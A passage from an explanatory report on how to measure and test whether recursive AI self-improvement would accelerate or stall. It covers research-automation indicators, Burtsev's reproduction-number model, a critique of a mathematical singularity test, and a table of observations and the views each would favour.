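CSET arranges research skills as a ladder that starts with engineering and rises through running experiments and having ideas to setting the direction of research. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Evidence of progress on those rungs may appear only shortly before full automation, so CSET suggests watching how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

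Some of the company indicators could help show whether people will remain a bottleneck. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, progress may be fast but will still depend on them. If companies give more compute to experiments designed by AI than to those designed by people, they probably trust its research judgement. Most of the indicators, though, track how much of the work AI does, which can rise whether or not improvements are getting harder to find.

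GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if much of AI's work has little value.

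The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on recursive self-improvement on 30 November 2026, partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track it. The primer reserves the term for full automation and says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also notes that each generation of AI shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. The share of work done by AI can therefore show whether development is approaching full automation, but we also need to know how much improvement each cycle produces.

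CSET doubts that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because both sides can explain away surprises. If AI is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a lack of general intelligence and the other sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix. If AI automates more tasks, sceptics can say those were the easy ones. Each side therefore has good reason to write down its predictions, with a date and a number, before an experiment.

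### Burtsev's reproduction number

A theory can help by specifying which numbers to measure. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It is the strength of the feedback divided by how quickly further progress gets harder:

reproduction number = (share of the benefit that survives × potential benefit to research) / increase in difficulty

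Suppose a small gain in ability makes research 8% more productive, but only 60% of this benefit survives testing and reaches the next system. If the gain also makes the next improvement 4% harder to find, the reproduction number is 0.6 × 8 / 4 = 1.2. Because this number is above one, the effects of an extra improvement would grow from one development cycle to the next, whereas they would fade if it were below one.

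Adding researchers or chips from outside speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change this number, because it also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying feedback. In one of his simulations, the number stays below one, yet feedback shortens the time to a milestone from 24 years to just over 21. In another, the number rises slightly above one and falls back before the milestone. He chose the inputs to illustrate the possibilities, not to forecast dates.

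Feedback above the threshold can also be hard to notice at first. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to affect research, an extra gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research effort is available. One year of faster progress at a company is therefore not enough to identify feedback of this strength.

Burtsev measures ability by the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices, so that cheaper chips don't count as better software. He admits that existing evidence doesn't separate the quantities in his formula. Comparing successive generations would separate them, at least for a small system. The control run measures how quickly the work gets harder, and the untouched program measures how much better the improver gets. In the invented table, the second row implies a reproduction number of about 0.8 and the third about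 1.4.

Such a test could still miss feedback between organisations. In Burtsev's model, every company can be below the threshold while the industry as a whole is above it, because each company's improvements help the others. A negative result for one isolated system would therefore be stronger evidence for Hanson's view of small groups than for a general stall.

### Ruling runaway growth in or out

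Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions that would prove or rule out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose capability, *I*, always improves at a rate of at least *a* × *I*^*p*, where *a* is a positive constant. If *p* is above one, capability reaches infinity after no more than this time:

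*I*₀^(1−*p*) / (*a* × (*p*−1))

Here *I*₀ is the starting level. If *I*₀ is 1 and improvement starts at 10% a year, the limit is 20 years when *p* is 1.5 and 100 years when *p* is 1.1. If instead the rate never exceeds *a* × *I*^*p* with *p* at most 1, capability stays finite at every date.

Jafari and colleagues estimate *p* by plotting the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability over a moving period and taking the slope. They also give a formula for the number of measurements needed. Suppose the logarithm of the rate has a random error of 0.3 and the logarithm of capability varies by 0.5 over the period. Detecting a *p* of 1.5 with 80% probability would then take about nine independent measurements, but detecting a *p* of 1.1 would take about 220, or more than four years of weekly data. The test could therefore detect strong feedback but would often miss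 feedback just above the threshold.

This weakens the proposed safety certificate. In places, Jafari and colleagues would certify that runaway growth is impossible if the test fails to find a slope above one and physical limits hold. But failing to find such a slope in a few noisy measurements is weak evidence that it is absent. Elsewhere they require the whole margin of error to lie below one, which is safer but still covers only the range of capability measured so far.

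Physical limits such as electrical power and memory bandwidth restrict how much a data centre can compute, but better software can get more improvement out of each computation. The proof therefore also has to assume that this benefit grows no faster than roughly in proportion to capability, which is close to the point in dispute.

The slope also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Jafari and colleagues are wrong to say that rescaling the benchmark results doesn't affect it. If capability is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, it grows in proportion to its level, and the slope is one. Counting doublings instead gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is a constant rise, and the slope is zero. A test of this kind means little unless people have agreed on the scale first.

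Even a sound certificate would not show that returns diminish, because growth can be faster than exponential and still stay finite. Jafari and colleagues' rules for measurement are more useful here. Under these rules, researchers would publish and freeze the test tasks and scoring methods in advance, and two unrelated sets of benchmarks would have to give the same answer.

### What a useful theorem would have to prove

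A proof that software efficiency has a ceiling would not settle the question, because it would not show how quickly a system could approach that ceiling. Suppose no software could be more than a million times as efficient as today's. One system might double its efficiency every month and reach the ceiling in 20 months, while another might take a thousand years. The existing formal limits either leave the speed open in this way or apply only to special kinds of system.

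A useful impossibility theorem would limit the rate of improvement. Since each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, the theorem would have to show that each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last, starting near today's level of ability. Unlike the lower bound on matrix multiplication, it would also have to cover every way of improving the system and hold even if the system can run experiments and read new data.

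An existence proof would have to describe a system whose gains don't shrink for many rounds on fixed hardware. Such a system is too easy to find if one can choose the problem. If solving each puzzle in a series reveals a method that halves the work of solving the next, any program that can follow instructions will speed up every round, because the puzzles are built that way. One can just as easily build a series in which each puzzle takes ten times as much work as the last and solving it reveals nothing useful.

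Some problems allow recursive software to escape diminishing returns and others don't, so no theorem can show that it always escapes or always stalls. A theorem about AI would have to assume something about how real research problems relate to one another, such as how often solving one helps to solve the next. Only experiments could show whether that assumption is true.

### Possible observations

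In this table, "fixed inputs" means that chips, money and human help stay the same.

| Observation | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Later generations do no better than the first on untouched programs | Recursion stalls |
| Later generations do better on untouched programs, but their own gains keep shrinking over ten rounds | Recursion stalls, or the feedback in this system is too weak |
| A system's own gains hold steady or grow over ten rounds with fixed inputs | Recursion escapes, at least over that range |
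| A system stalls when it can edit only its harness, but not when it can also retrain its model | The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback |
| Ten times the research labour brings hardly any extra progress on the same chips | Recursion stalls on fixed hardware |
| A company's progress keeps speeding up for several years while its staff and compute stay level | Recursion escapes |
| A company's progress slows whenever its research compute stops growing | Recursion stalls on fixed hardware, though feedback through revenue could still sustain the industry |
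| A proof that each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the last | Recursion stalls |
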